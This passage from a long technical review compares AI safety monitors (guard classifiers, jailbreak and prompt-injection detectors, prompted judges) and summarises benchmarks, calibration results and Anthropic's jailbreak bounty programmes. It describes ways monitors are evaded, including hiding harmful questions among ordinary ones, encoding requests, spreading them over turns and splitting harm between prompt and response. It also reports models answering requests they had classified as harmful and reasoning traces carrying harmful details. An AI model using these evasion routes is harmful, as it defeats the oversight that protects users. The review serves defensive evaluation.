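Mariaccia and colleagues included these detectors because, they argue, a real safeguard has to deal with many kinds of misuse. Their results suggest that a jailbreak detector is not enough on its own, but they are weak evidence about classifiers trained on harmful content.

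NVIDIA's NeMo performed best of the products, but it is a prompted judge, because it ran on GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. It detected about as many direct harmful requests as GPT-4 and performed worse overall mainly because it flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

BELLS also chose products that GuardBench, an earlier benchmark, had not covered. This excluded some of the best-known finetuned content classifiers, because GuardBench had tested mainly IBM's Granite models and versions of Llama Guard. BELLS did include Llama Guard 4, but only for the direct prompts. Llama Guard 4's category rates average 63%, compared with 75 to 86% for the six general models. The evidence in BELLS that general models beat true content classifiers therefore comes from Llama Guard 4 alone.

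Llama Guard 4 outperformed the general models in one category, expert advice, where it detected 47% compared with their 3 to 30%. The general models were instructed to look only for harm, and a request for expert advice can break a policy without looking harmful.

### Models that answer requests they classify as harmful

Mariaccia and colleagues also compared each general model's verdict on a prompt with how that model responded when given the prompt as an ordinary request. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it had correctly classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

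Those percentages may be too high. The chart behind them counts mismatches in both directions, including prompts that a model classified as benign but refused to answer. An answer to a harmful request can also be harmless, for example if it discusses the risks and gives no instructions.

Even so, the gap suggests a simple safeguard. A provider could have the model classify each request before answering it, and withhold the answer if the request is classified as harmful. This adds a second call for every request. It would probably help most with models such as Mistral Large, which often comply with requests that they can classify as harmful.

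### BELLS-O: a tie on harmful requests and responses

Waibl and colleagues separated the tasks that BELLS had combined. They tested each specialised system only on its main purpose, comparing content classifiers with general models on harmful requests and responses, and jailbreak detectors with general models on attacks. They gave every general model the same short prompt, which asked for a 1 or a 0, and turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible.

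The table shows some of the results for content moderation. The times are for one request at a time.

| Monitor | Type | Harmful requests detected | False positive rate | Harmful responses detected | False positive rate | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Classifier | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.72 |
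| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.43 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Classifier | 92.9% | 0.3% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.17 |
| WildGuard | Classifier | 92.5% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 74.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 0.0% | not timed |
| Llama Guard 4 | Classifier | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 64.6% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
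| ShieldGemma 2B | Classifier | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

The leading systems on each task have detection rates of 93 to 96%, and they include both specialised classifiers and general language models. Detection rates vary much more within each type than between the best of each. Among classifiers, for example, detection on requests ranges from 18% to 95%.

To decide whether two leaders really differ, Waibl and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts where the two systems disagree:

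χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Qwen3Guard detected 40 harmful requests that gpt-oss-120b missed, and gpt-oss-120b detected 23 that Qwen3Guard missed. McNemar's test with continuity correction gives χ² = (40 − 23 − 1)² / (40 + 23) = 4.1. If the two systems were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Because the researchers compared ten pairs of systems, they required a probability below 0.5% and counted this pair as a tie. Qwen3Guard may still be slightly better, by up to about three percentage points.

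The results for general models depend on the prompt. In a separate trial, Waibl and colleagues gave four of these models two longer prompts, one of which listed the harm categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5% with either prompt, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1% with one and 89.8% with the other. A buyer could therefore get higher scores from Claude than those in the table by adjusting the prompt.

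Ministral ranked first at detecting harmful responses, but its score may be inflated because a modified model from Mistral, the company that makes Ministral, wrote all the responses in that test. In an early run on requests, Ministral detected a suspiciously high 97% of the harmful ones. This fell to 94% after the researchers had other models paraphrase the machine-written requests, while no other system's score changed much. They paraphrased the responses too, but had no human-written responses to check whether this removed the advantage. Ministral also wrongly flagged 6.9% of harmless responses, far more than the other leading systems.

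An average can also hide a serious weakness in one type of harm. GPT-5.2 caught 99% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but only 67% of those about self-harm. Llama Guard 4 caught 42% of hate speech. OpenAI's free moderation service caught 95% of requests involving physical harm but 38% of those involving scams and manipulation. Each figure comes from about 100 prompts and could be off by roughly nine points, but these gaps are much larger.

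### Why the two studies differ

A good classifier was already available in early 2025, but BELLS didn't include one. Although Qwen3Guard came out after the BELLS tests, WildGuard dates from 2024 and detects 92.5% of harmful requests in BELLS-O, only slightly less than the leaders. Newer classifiers don't always detect more, since Llama Guard 4 is newer than WildGuard and detects far less.

The choice of products explains more of the difference between BELLS and BELLS-O. LLM Guard and a later version of Prompt Guard appear in BELLS-O only as detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injection, so their near-zero scores on direct requests no longer lower the results for classifiers. Llama Guard 4 did poorly in both content tests, detecting 63% of direct requests in BELLS and 70% in BELLS-O, which suggests that BELLS-O wasn't much easier for classifiers.

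The results for Lakera Guard, which its developer built to detect both harmful content and attacks, are harder to interpret. Its detection of harmful requests rose from 66.5% to 89.6%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 10% to 20%. The product, its threshold and the test prompts could all have contributed to these increases.

Familiarity with public data doesn't seem to explain why Qwen3Guard tied with the best general models. Classifiers might have had an advantage from training on some of the test prompts, since Waibl and colleagues took 420 of their 1,100 harmful requests from public datasets. Qwen3Guard detected 98% of these requests and 91% of the 300 that the researchers wrote by hand, but general models showed a similar drop, from 98% to 89% for gpt-oss-120b and from 94% to 82% for GPT-5.2. On the handwritten prompts alone, Qwen3Guard was still level with the best general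 models.

Both studies excluded borderline prompts from their scores, so the exclusion can't explain why the results changed, although it can make the best systems look more alike than they are. Qwen3Guard ranked first because of its strict mode, and would have detected only 82% of harmful requests in its looser mode. Strict mode produced no false alarms among the 300 harmless prompts because none of them was borderline, but it did worse than the looser mode on ToxicChat.

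### A comparison on harder items

Hu, at the Illinois Institute of Technology, tested six general models and four finetuned guard models on the same set of about 1,400 items from seven public datasets. Many of the items are more ambiguous than the prompts in BELLS-O. They include harmless questions with alarming wording, implied insults, and descriptions of everyday behaviour that the model has to judge as moral or immoral.

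The guard models raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated, but several missed more harmful items outside the areas their documentation covers. The pattern stayed the same when Hu removed any one of the seven datasets. Some of the missed harmful items reflect mismatched policies, as with those ShieldGemma missed on BeaverTails.

The comparison also favours the guard models more than BELLS-O did, because the general models were small and fairly old. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, a rate almost any guard model would improve on. The larger Qwen2.5 32B flagged 19% of harmless items and missed 9% of harmful ones. GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu ran for reference, flagged 10% and missed 19%. All three false positive rates are much higher than those of the leading general models in BELLS-O, which were near zero, so a buyer shouldn't expect near-zero rates on ambiguous text.

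Reasoning can change which mistakes a model makes. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones. A version that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering flagged only 17% of harmless items but missed 21% of harmful ones. BELLS-O tested general models with reasoning turned off, so its results may not show what the same models could do if they reasoned first.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

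Waibl and colleagues compared how well 14 general models and five dedicated detectors detect attacks. They used four jailbreak datasets and two prompt injection datasets. In prompt injection, text given to a model contains instructions meant to override its original ones. The table shows results averaged across the datasets for each task.

| Monitor | Type | Jailbreaks detected | False positive rate | Injections detected | False positive rate |
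|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Detector | 95% | 82% | 96% | 14% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 73% | 59% | 92% | under 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Detector | 52% | 31% | 58% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 91% | 16% | 66% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 88% | 15% | 69% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 86% | 13% | 53% | 2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | General | 68% | 6% | 53% | 2% |

Lakera Guard detected the most jailbreaks, but it also flagged most harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper. General models had higher median detection than the dedicated detectors on three of the four jailbreak datasets, all except a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in the wild. The researchers used no harmless prompts from that collection, so a detector that flags anything resembling a jailbreak isn't penalised there for false alarms.

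The detectors' false positive rates are high partly because the researchers labelled harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers as benign, so a detector built to recognise the wrapper scores a false positive when it does. One dataset, in which every harmless prompt wraps the same sentence, also makes up a third of the average. On the researchers' own jailbreaks, Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 13% of harmless prompts, compared with its average of 31%.

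The detectors would still miss attacks if the labels were changed. When the researchers hid a harmful question in a list of ordinary ones, PIGuard and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 caught under 7%, while the median general model caught about 90%. A general model can recognise the harmful question even when nothing around it looks like a known attack. Prompt Guard 2 also caught none of the requests that the researchers encoded.

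Waibl and colleagues found that general models do better than dedicated jailbreak detectors at finding harm inside a jailbreak wrapper. A classifier trained on harmful content might be able to find it too, but they didn't run Qwen3Guard, WildGuard or the other content classifiers on the jailbreaks, so their result doesn't show that general models do better than every specialised classifier.

Newer or larger general models did not reliably catch more attacks, contrary to what the BELLS researchers expected. GPT-5.4 caught fewer jailbreaks than GPT-5.2, and Ministral 14B caught fewer than Ministral 3B, though GPT-5.4 and Ministral 14B also raised fewer false alarms. Of the six pairs that Waibl and colleagues compared, only gpt-oss showed a large gain in detection with size, from 67% for the 20b model to 88% for the 120b model. The 20b model is also hard to use as a monitor, since it gave no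 usable verdict on a quarter of the attack prompts, usually because it refused to answer. Its 67% detection rate excludes those prompts.

On prompt injection, Lakera Guard and PIGuard were well ahead of the general models. But the researchers asked the general models whether a prompt was harmful, and an injected instruction can be harmless in itself. One of the two datasets contains many such injections, and GPT-5.2 caught 37% of the attacks in it, while PIGuard caught 85%. On the other dataset, they caught 96% and 99%. A general model might come much closer to PIGuard if its prompt described prompt injection, but the researchers did not test this.

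### Latency and price

On content moderation, the median specialised system was five times faster than the median general model, partly because of where the models ran. Waibl and colleagues ran most of the classifiers on rented hardware and excluded network time, whereas most general models ran on a provider's servers and their times included the network. Among systems that ran on providers' servers, the specialised ones were about three times faster, typically taking 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, while the median general model took almost a second.

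That difference matters mainly when a user has to wait for the check. Waibl and colleagues tested no multi-turn conversations, and most of their prompts were short, so checking long chats would take longer and cost more.

Prices depend more on how a company runs a model than on the model's type. Checking 1,000 requests cost about $0.03 with Ministral 3B, $0.06 with gpt-oss-120b and $0.49 with GPT-5.2. Qwen3Guard cost $0.13 when it handled one request at a time on a rented processor, but $0.004 when it handled hundreds together on a cheaper one. Those savings require enough traffic to keep the processor busy. At the study's rate of $1.50 an hour, renting the cheaper processor all day costs $36, which would pay for about 560,000 checks with gpt-oss-120b. A company with fewer daily requests would spend less on the general model.

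### What a buyer could choose for each task

A finetuned classifier such as Qwen3Guard is the best starting point for screening ordinary requests and responses for familiar types of harm when users are waiting for an answer. Buyers should test both of its modes on a sample of their own harmless traffic, because the published false positive rates come from easy cases. If traffic is light or speed matters little, gpt-oss-120b is a reasonable alternative. A company with unusual rules needs a model that takes a policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. The 20b version of that model detected about 90% of harmful content in BELLS-O with no false alarms.

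A buyer could use GPT-5.2 or gpt-oss-120b to find harmful requests inside jailbreaks, preferably as a way to select conversations for a further check. Both models flagged about 15% of harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts, which is too many for automatic blocking if users often experiment with such prompts. A company that wants to record every apparent attack might prefer a dedicated detector, but would first need to test it on encoded and disguised requests.

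For prompt injection, PIGuard has the best published balance between detection and false alarms. The two datasets contain only 462 attacks in total, so a buyer should also test it on injections hidden in the kinds of documents and web pages their own system reads.

A buyer who rents a monitor also needs to repeat these tests from time to time. In Waibl and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's detection rate for harmful requests fell by four percentage points over six months, although the model name stayed the same, and Lakera Guard's false positive rate rose from 16% to 20%.

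## Which ordinary conversations do text monitors get wrong?

The detection rates in BELLS-O come from short messages that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. People also ask chatbots how to kill a mosquito, use professional jargon, talk for dozens of turns, and write in Turkish or Hindi. Text monitors can misjudge these conversations even when nobody is trying to fool them.

### Harmless text with alarming words

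A finetuned classifier only has to learn enough to separate harmful from harmless examples in its training data. If "kill" appears mostly in harmful examples, relying on that word lowers the training loss, and the classifier may then flag a question about killing a mosquito.

Lek and colleagues showed guard models a prompt one tenth at a time and recorded the score after each piece. In a prompt from XSTest, the scores of several models jumped from low to nearly certain at the phrase "credit card details". Moving the phrase elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the verdict.

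They also measured how often guard models flag harmless prompts from PHTest, the set that includes the mosquito question. WildGuard classified only 77% of them correctly. The table shows each model's PHTest result alongside its average F1 on six test sets that mix harmful and harmless items, and its expected calibration error on all seven sets.

| Guard model | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged | Average F1 | Calibration error |
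|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 7% | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12% | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 20% | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 20% | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23% | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.26 |

A model can have a low figure in the first column without taking context into account. At the standard threshold, ShieldGemma 27B rarely flags harmless prompts because it rarely flags anything. LLaDA-Guard's result is more informative because the model matched WildGuard's F1 while flagging about half as many harmless prompts.

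Lek and colleagues attribute the improvement to LLaDA-Guard's reconstruction method, in which every word of the text affects the score. That is plausible, but they compared the method with direct verdicts from the same weights on five other datasets, not PHTest. The base model or the mix of training data could also have helped.

A classifier that does well on one set of alarming but harmless prompts may do poorly on another. XSTest and PHTest both include such prompts, and WildGuard had the highest F1 of all the models on XSTest's prompts, at 0.95. A buyer who checked only XSTest would have expected far fewer false alarms than WildGuard raised on PHTest.

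Lek and colleagues also used NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection. A Granite Guardian model flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one such word and 12 of 113 with three. WildGuard flagged 1 and 3, Qwen3Guard flagged 0 and 4, and LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Most of these differences are only a few prompts, but they suggest that a harmless prompt is more likely to be flagged when it contains more of these words.

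### Accurate classifiers with unreliable probabilities

WildGuard, NemoGuard and Qwen3Guard are among the most accurate models in the table, yet Llama Guard 3 is better calibrated than all three. Calibration also varies widely between types of text, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's calibration error is 0.03 on XSTest, 0.21 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.24 on PHTest.

This makes it risky to choose a threshold by treating the score as the probability that a conversation is harmful. A provider might block everything scored above 0.9, expecting at most one block in ten to be a mistake. If the scores are 0.2 too high on its traffic, about three in ten blocks could be mistakes.

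Confident errors cause the most trouble because human review can miss them. If a provider sends only prompts scoring between 0.2 and 0.8 to a human reviewer, the reviewer never sees a harmless prompt that scored 0.99. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard gave substantially more wrong verdicts with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard did. Llama Guard 4 had an average cross-entropy loss of 1.69 across the seven sets, far worse than the 0.69 from answering 0.5 every time, so some of its mistakes were probably extremely confident.

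Some of Qwen3Guard's miscalibration comes from its strict mode, which counts borderline items as unsafe. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports a calibration error of 0.04 for the 0.6B version on OpenAI Moderation, where Lek and colleagues had measured 0.29. Pham and colleagues also found a higher F1, 0.79 compared with 0.66, as one would expect if they had counted borderline items as safe. Choosing the mode that fits the policy may therefore improve the model's probabilities as well as its verdicts.

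Temperature scaling, the usual correction, works less well on text that differs from the data used to fit it. Pham and colleagues fitted it on their own validation data and tested it on three datasets with formats or policies new to their model. It reduced the average calibration error from 0.30 to 0.18. Adding a penalty for overconfidence during training reduced the error to 0.08.

A provider that sets the threshold on its own harmless conversations doesn't need reliable probabilities, only scores that are mostly higher for harmful conversations.

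### Specialised subjects

In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations is therefore asking for help with misrepresentation. A classifier that has learned only the ordinary meaning of "haircut" is unlikely to flag the request.

*ExpGuard* tests this weakness with 2,275 items, of which 964 are about finance, 771 about medicine and 540 about law. The table gives F1 scores, including those for a version of ExpGuard trained without the specialised examples.

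| Monitor | Specialised prompts | Specialised responses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| ExpGuard without specialised examples | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| ExpGuard | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The specialised training examples account for nearly all of ExpGuard's nine-point lead over WildGuard on prompts, but less than one point of its 15-point lead on responses. ExpGuard's other training data probably explains most of the lead on responses, so that lead is weak evidence that classifiers need specialised knowledge.

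The gain on prompts may also be smaller in practice. The same process produced the training examples and the test items, so ExpGuard had already learned from prompts written in the test's style. Experts checked the language models' labels only for finance, and those experts were several of the paper's own authors, who had worked in banking. Their kappa with the models was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses, but they were reviewing existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than labeling from scratch.

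Some of the labels depend on an unusually broad policy. One question labelled harmful asks how to do arbitrage betting, which means placing bets with several bookmakers to profit whatever the result. The paper's explanation is that this isn't always illegal, but many platforms forbid it. A monitor that lets the question through may be following a reasonable policy. Policy also partly explains the near-zero scores for OpenAI's moderation service, which has no category for most financial or legal misconduct.

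### Long conversations

A user can spread a harmful request over several messages that would each look harmless alone. In an example from *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026), a user says he is writing a crime novel, asks how the villain would explain his method of avoiding detection, and then asks for specific technical details. A monitor that receives only the last message lacks the context to identify what the details are for.

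A monitor can miss harmful content even when it processes the whole text. When Lek and colleagues padded prompts with harmless filler, several guard models did much worse if the harmful phrase came early in a long text. LLaDA-Guard, which processes text in both directions, stayed close to its best score.

The cost of monitoring also grows quickly with length. Suppose each turn adds U tokens from the user and R from the chatbot, and the monitor rereads the whole conversation after each of n turns. In total it reads

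(U + R) × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. If U and R are both 100, that comes to 11,000 tokens for a 10-turn conversation and 42,000 for a 20-turn one, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the cost. A decoder can avoid much of the rereading, but its stored computations take up memory for as long as the conversation stays open.

Kim tried to save tokens by removing the chatbot's answers and putting the user's messages into one list before classification. This compression shortens an average test conversation from about 3,100 tokens to 175. Kim finetuned three guard models on 779 conversations, either in full or compressed, and tested them on SafeDialBench, a set of multi-turn jailbreaks. The table shows the share of attacks detected, averaged over three training runs.

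| Guard model | Full conversation | List with dashes | Numbered list | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75% | 24% | 25% | 17% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99% | 68% | 88% | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 94% | 34% | 31% |

Compression lowered detection in eight of the nine cases. Kim emphasises the exception, Qwen3Guard's 39-point rise to 94%, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Qwen3Guard detected only 34% when the same messages had numbers instead of dashes, which suggests that it was responding more to layout than to content. Its result on full conversations was also exactly 54.9% in all three runs, while every other model's results varied, so the training may have had no effect. Kim reports no false positive rate on SafeDialBench, so the 94% could also come from a model that flags nearly everything.

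Kim did measure false alarms on a smaller set of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations. Llama Guard 3 detected 98% of these attacks in every compressed layout and wrongly flagged only one or two harmless conversations, so the compressed text evidently held enough information to identify the attacks. The same kind of model missed at least three quarters of the attacks in SafeDialBench, so what it had learned seems not to have transferred to new types of attack.

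Throwing away the answers also makes some harm impossible to detect. In the conversation about buying a tiger, only the user's harmless question would remain. A provider could use compression to choose which conversations get a full check, but it shouldn't replace that check with any of Kim's models.

These results also provide little evidence about long conversations in which nobody is attempting a jailbreak. Tests for multi-turn harm consist mainly of deliberate jailbreaks, and a person who gradually reveals a plan to hurt himself may write very differently from someone attempting one.

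### Languages other than English

A classifier trained mostly on English may not recognise a request in Thai that it would recognise in English. *PolyGuard* tries to solve this with 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuard's data, and the rest come from real conversations with chatbots. On the project's own translated test, PolyGuard scores an F1 of 0.87 on prompts, and Llama Guard 3 scores 0.68. PolyGuard has an advantage there because the test and most of its training data come from WildGuard.

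Tests from other sources had more mixed results. The table shows each model's F1 in English, then in other languages. DuoGuard is a guard model that its developers evaluated in only four widely used languages.

| Test set | PolyGuard (Qwen 7B) | Llama Guard 3 | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.74 → 0.70 | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.49 |
| MultiJail | 0.94 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.89 → 0.42 |
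| XSafety | 0.72 → 0.35 | 0.61 → 0.26 | 0.61 → 0.26 |

On the first two sets, PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 lose 2 to 8 points, while DuoGuard loses 21 and 47, so training on more languages seems to help. But all three models lose 35 to 37 points on XSafety. The similarity of these losses suggests that much of the drop comes from XSafety itself, for example from its short prompts or its labels.

Copying labels from English to other languages repeats each labelling mistake in every language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guard model, reports that an English test set labelled many harmless prompts as harmful, so the guard appeared to miss more harmful prompts than it did. The developers judged the labels by their own policy, so some of these cases may be disagreements about policy rather than labelling mistakes.

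Translated tests can't show whether a monitor recognises harms that depend on local laws or customs. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors in 13 language settings. Language models extracted rules from 17 regional regulations and wrote the test items directly in the local language. Some of the harmless questions mention forbidden things for a legitimate purpose, to catch monitors that react to the words alone. Annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average, so many of these items are hard for people too. Zhao and colleagues' model has the highest F1 on the test, but they trained it on data made by the same process.

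Guard models don't always perform best in English. On the English and Chinese prompts in Wu, Chen and colleagues' *TRACE* (2026), 17 of 18 guard models had a higher F1 in Chinese. F1 also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items, which may differ between the two languages, but there is no sign of a general weakness in Chinese.

Languages with little training data are more worrying. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test based on written policies for African languages, reports English F1 scores of 0.97 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 0.99 for a general Qwen model, but warns that such high scores don't carry over to low-resource languages. Chat models seem to have improved more here, since *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) found that leading models' rates of unsafe answers differed by at most one point between high- and low-resource languages.

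### Reasoning traces and records of tool use

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can contain harmful material that the answer leaves out. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model asked how to hide mace, a defensive spray, from airport security. The model describes ways of concealing it in its reasoning, then refuses in its answer.

To test whether guard models notice this, Wu and colleagues gave 1,993 prompts to four models, two of which had been modified to stop refusing. They kept 5,000 combinations of prompt, trace and answer. Three other language models labelled each part by majority vote. People reviewed a part only when no model in the majority had quoted its evidence exactly.

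The 18 guard models averaged an F1 of 0.76 on prompts, 0.71 on answers and 0.66 on traces. WildGuard fell from 0.86 on prompts to 0.60 on traces, mainly because it missed harmful traces. Harm was less common in the traces (46%) than in the prompts (57%), but that difference would lower F1 by only about 0.02 for a monitor that catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

Classifiers probably miss harmful reasoning traces because the traces often combine harmful details with remarks about why the model should refuse. A classifier trained on finished answers may treat those remarks as a sign that the text is safe. A large drop in score isn't inevitable, since YuFeng-XGuard 8B scored 0.88 on prompts and 0.84 on traces. A missed trace matters more if the provider shows traces to users.

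The drop is much larger for records of tool use. An AI agent that sends emails or edits files leaves a log of instructions, tool calls and results, and a leak of private data may be a single line in the middle. Pham and colleagues tested chat-trained guard models on ATBench, a set of such logs. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.07 and Qwen3Guard 0.6B had 0.10, although the Qwen model scored 0.75 to 0.85 on four sets of chat prompts. Its calibration error on the logs was 0.49, so a provider couldn't rely on low confidence to identify unfamiliar text.

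As a remedy, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a longer conversation, a single-agent log and a multi-agent log. They then finetuned the small Qwen3Guard on all the versions. Ordinary finetuning on this data raised F1 on ATBench from 0.10 to 0.47. They also tried adding the overconfidence penalty and a second loss term. The second term trains the model to represent versions of the same case similarly. With both additions, F1 rose to 0.66 and the calibration error fell to 0.08. Performance on ordinary chat hardly changed.

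An F1 of 0.66 still leaves many errors. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless logs, flagging every log would give an F1 of 0.67. The finetuned model's scores are more useful than the original's for deciding which logs need a closer look, but they don't justify letting the model approve an agent's actions on its own.

### Which errors more training data has reduced

More training data has helped classifiers most when it added kinds of text they hadn't seen, such as technical prompts, other languages or tool-use logs. It has done less to stop them from reacting to alarming words. Qwen3Guard had a much larger training set than LLaDA-Guard, which was finetuned on only 40,000 examples, yet in strict mode it flagged more of PHTest. The training method may matter more than the amount of data.

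Prompted judges handle unfamiliar formats better than chat-trained guard models do, but they still make many errors. On ATBench, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.67 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.62. Both scored far above the chat-trained guard models but below AgentDoG, a 4B model trained on agents' logs, which had 0.71. On TRACE, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b dropped from 0.87 on prompts to 0.80 on traces, a much smaller drop than WildGuard's.

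Judges also share some of the classifiers' other faults. Hu found them overconfident and prone to flagging harmless but ambiguous text. The judges in BELLS missed most harmful requests for expert advice. A provider whose users ask about medicine, law or money should therefore write rules for these subjects into the judge's policy and test the judge on examples that a professional has labelled.

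## How well do text classifiers withstand people trying to evade them?

BELLS-O uses a fixed list of jailbreaks, but a real attacker tries something else when an attempt fails. Developers therefore also pay outside red-teamers to attack their systems. Anthropic has published results from several rounds of such attacks. Its classifiers made jailbreaks much harder to find, but skilled people with enough time still found them.

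### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype of the first Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic had trained on data generated from written rules. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, they invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Each red-teamer received the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had to find a single method to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method got answered, and paid out $95,000 in total.

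A language model graded each answer against a checklist for that question, based on what a model without safeguards had written. An answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the model without safeguards. Red-teamers learned which of their answers had passed and could usually resubmit once. This gave them more feedback than a real attacker without expertise would get.

No red-teamer got the guarded model to answer all ten questions. Nine of the 113 reports succeeded on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best red-teamer succeeded on six across all their reports. Some of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers. Their answers earned checklist points by being long, but Sharma and colleagues believe many were much less helpful than an unguarded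 model's answers.

Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success is of limited use to someone following a long technical procedure. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Assuming independence favours the defender, though, because a method that works on one question is likely to work on similar ones. An attacker may also be able to look up a missing step elsewhere.

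To measure what the classifiers contributed, the researchers took a random tenth of the red-teamers' queries and compared how often they succeeded against different versions of the system:

| System | Queries that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude without safety training | 16% |
| Claude with ordinary safety training | 14% |
| Plus a classifier on the input | 2% |
| Plus classifiers on input and output | 0.5% |

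The classifiers stopped about 96% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. The success rate against the unguarded model was low, probably because red-teamers had changed their questions so much to avoid the classifiers that even this model often gave no harmful answer. A success rate of 0.5% per query is less safe than it sounds, since a persistent attacker can send hundreds of queries.

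The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which no company could accept in a product.

It is also unclear how much can be concluded from the red-teamers' failure to find a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400. If discoveries occur at a steady rate, finding none in that time is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one per 1,600 hours. The result would be even weaker evidence about attackers with more skill or better tools than the bounty participants.

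### The updated version and the public challenge

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the constitution's list of harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller underlying model. With rules covering only chemical weapons, this version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real increase. With rules covering all four kinds of weapons, the same method gave a false positive rate of about 1.7% on ordinary traffic.

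On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the updated classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also let fewer attacks through than three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as judges, and added fewer refusals. However, nobody was adapting these prompts when they failed.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, which participants had to pass in order. Of the 13,960 people who tried it, 339 passed at least one question, and those 339 spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight until the last two days, when four people did. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

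Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real deployment it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix the weaknesses those users had found.

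Finding one universal jailbreak in the challenge and none in the bounty does not show that the updated classifiers were weaker than the prototype. At a rate of one per 3,700 hours, red-teamers working for 4,720 hours would find none about 28% of the time.

### Reading the prompt and response together

If separate classifiers check the input and the output, an attacker could split the evidence of harm between the prompt and the response so that each looks harmless on its own. An exchange classifier, which reads both together, detects this attack when it can follow the connection between them.

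Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs in new bounties, then tested two systems that use less compute and are built around exchange classifiers. They set the thresholds of the first three designs to refuse about 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions, again about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

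| Design | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
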